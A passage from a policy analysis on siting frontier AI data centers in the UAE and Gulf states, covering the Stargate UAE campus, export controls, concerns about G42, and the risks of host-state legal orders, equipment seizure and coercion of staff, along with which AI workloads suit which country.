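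The builders gave a more optimistic account. Earlier that month, the G42-backed developer Khazna told Fattah and colleagues that it would deliver the first 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter and had seen no drop in demand. OpenAI said it was making "good progress" in the UAE. The first phase of the campus was reportedly no longer called Stargate.

These accounts are compatible because a landlord can finish a building before its best-known tenant signs. Winston Ma, an AI investor and New York University professor, warned that without long-term commitments from Western companies, such projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". In November, OpenAI signed other agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Gulf funds were reportedly discussing whether to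 join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI can sell services and raise money in the UAE without keeping its best models there.

### Energy, capital and dependence

AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, lists the region's attractions as capital, land, energy and access to American technology partnerships. Abu Dhabi's MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals in July 2026, and Gulf state funds are significant backers of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the United States, a new site may wait years for a grid connection, and some counties have stopped approving data centers.

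Supporters also want partner countries to build on American rather than Chinese technology. World Journal's *川普放寬阿聯AI晶片出口管制 國安鷹派憂中國走後門* reports that Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, made this argument for the UAE rule. In the same article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the UAE a back door through which China could get American technology. He also expects the exports to worsen a chip shortage in the United States.

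The energy argument depends on whether chips or power are scarcer. Sending American chips to Abu Dhabi adds computing capacity if they would otherwise sit in warehouses waiting for electricity, but reduces capacity at home if American sites could power every available chip. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that the United States connects new sites to power faster than most countries. The Gulf's power supply is also limited, since Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) estimates that the full campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of current UAE demand.

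Opinions about G42 also differ. A report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, cited by DW, found that the UAE had cut all AI ties with China in 2023. In 2025, however, Commerce Department staff advised against loosening the export rules and warned that G42 used Huawei equipment and unsecured systems that outsiders could reach, according to a Politico report summarized by Mail.ru. The staff may have had information that the public doesn't, but an independent inspection of the systems would be better evidence than either account.

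Critics also question the motives for the decision. Days before President Trump's second inauguration, investors led by the Emirati security adviser agreed to buy 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company for $500 million. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) says it is unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing the controls. The government cites Emirati investment in the United States and support in the war with Iran.

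A developer would depend more on the host as the site grew. The Wall Street Journal put the cost of one gigawatt of servers and infrastructure at $50 billion or more. To be able to ignore threats from the host, a developer would need about as much spare capacity elsewhere, and few could afford to leave $50 billion of equipment idle. The host also depends on the developer, because it needs American chips, software and customers. This mutual dependence makes a sudden break unlikely in normal times, but it offers less protection in a war or a serious diplomatic dispute.

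### Legal orders, seizure and coercion

Brookings warns that even close allies may have laws that force companies to disclose data or change how they operate. In early 2025, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, the Washington Post reported. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest encryption option from British users. A developer can't withdraw a data center as easily as Apple withdrew a product feature.

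Governments can also pressure a company through its employees. In 2021, Russian agents told Google's top executive in Moscow that she would go to prison unless the company removed an opposition voting app within 24 hours, according to a later Washington Post report. Google removed it. Holding encryption keys in California wouldn't have helped, because the agents wanted a decision from headquarters and could threaten an employee to get it.

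A host government can seize equipment more easily than people. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia allowed its airlines to keep more than 400 leased foreign aircraft worth about $10 billion. The leasing companies had contracts and insurance, but many needed years in court to recover some of their losses. WilmerHale recommends checking the war exclusions in a data center's insurance in advance.

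The table shows how three common safeguards would work against a host state or its employees.

| Risk | Keys held in the US | No protected weights on site | US-run operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from storage | Strong protection | Nothing to steal | Some protection |
| Theft from running accelerators | Little protection | Nothing to steal | Some protection |
| Legal order for users' conversations | Protects stored copies | No protection | Little, since local law applies |
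| Coercion of local staff | Helps if they can't release keys | Limits what they can hand over | Fewer local staff to threaten |
| Seizure of the site | Protects stored weights | Protects weights | None |
| Loss of power or access | None | None | None |

Storing encryption keys remotely protects model weights best when the equipment is off. Weights are unencrypted while in use, and a state that controls the building could spend months attacking the accelerators that hold them.

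Even if the owner removes the weights, whoever seizes the site still has the chips. At the speed and efficiency assumed above, the roughly 100,000 GPUs in a 200-megawatt site could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The owner could withhold repairs and software updates, which would gradually reduce the value of the seized cluster but might not stop the first run.

Using American operators reduces the number of local people near the machines, but the host government still controls visas for the operators' staff and can arrest them. The UAE's cybersecurity chief wants operators to secure data centers as "sovereign assets", including their substations, cable routes and vendors' remote access (Khaleej Times, *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026). The advice is sound, but a government that protects a site this closely also gains more ways to control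 it.

A 2025 draft law in Saudi Arabia would let foreign governments run data centers there under their own law, much like embassies. Such an agreement could prevent routine legal orders from the host government, but like an embassy's protection, it would depend on that government keeping its word. In 1979, Iranian militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran with their government's support.

### Which workloads belong in which country

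Brookings argues that the useful question is which workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. In August 2026 it announced nine months of research on this, with funding from Google's charitable arm. Brookings hasn't answered the question yet, but the evidence so far supports some provisional answers.

Frontier training and research on unreleased models should stay in the developer's own country, or in a very close ally with comparable protection, because this work puts the newest weights and methods at risk. The Gulf's cheap power would have to save a great deal of money to justify the risk of doing it there.

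Serving the strongest model abroad also puts its weights at risk. The earlier calculation showed that distance adds too little delay to matter, although Brookings gives speed as a reason to keep such services close to users. A developer can therefore serve Gulf users from elsewhere until accelerators can credibly protect the weights from whoever controls the building.

Gulf sites are better suited to simulations, work on public data, and models whose weights are already public. Smaller or older models may also be suitable if their theft would do little harm. Losing a site would then mean losing computing time and hardware, but no secrets.

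The host government's own data belongs in the host country, preferably on isolated systems. An Emirati ministry has the same reasons to worry about American law as an American developer has about Emirati law. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order US companies to hand over data they control even when it is stored abroad. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. Holding its own encryption keys would protect a ministry's stored files from such an order, but an American-run model would still have to read them unencrypted.
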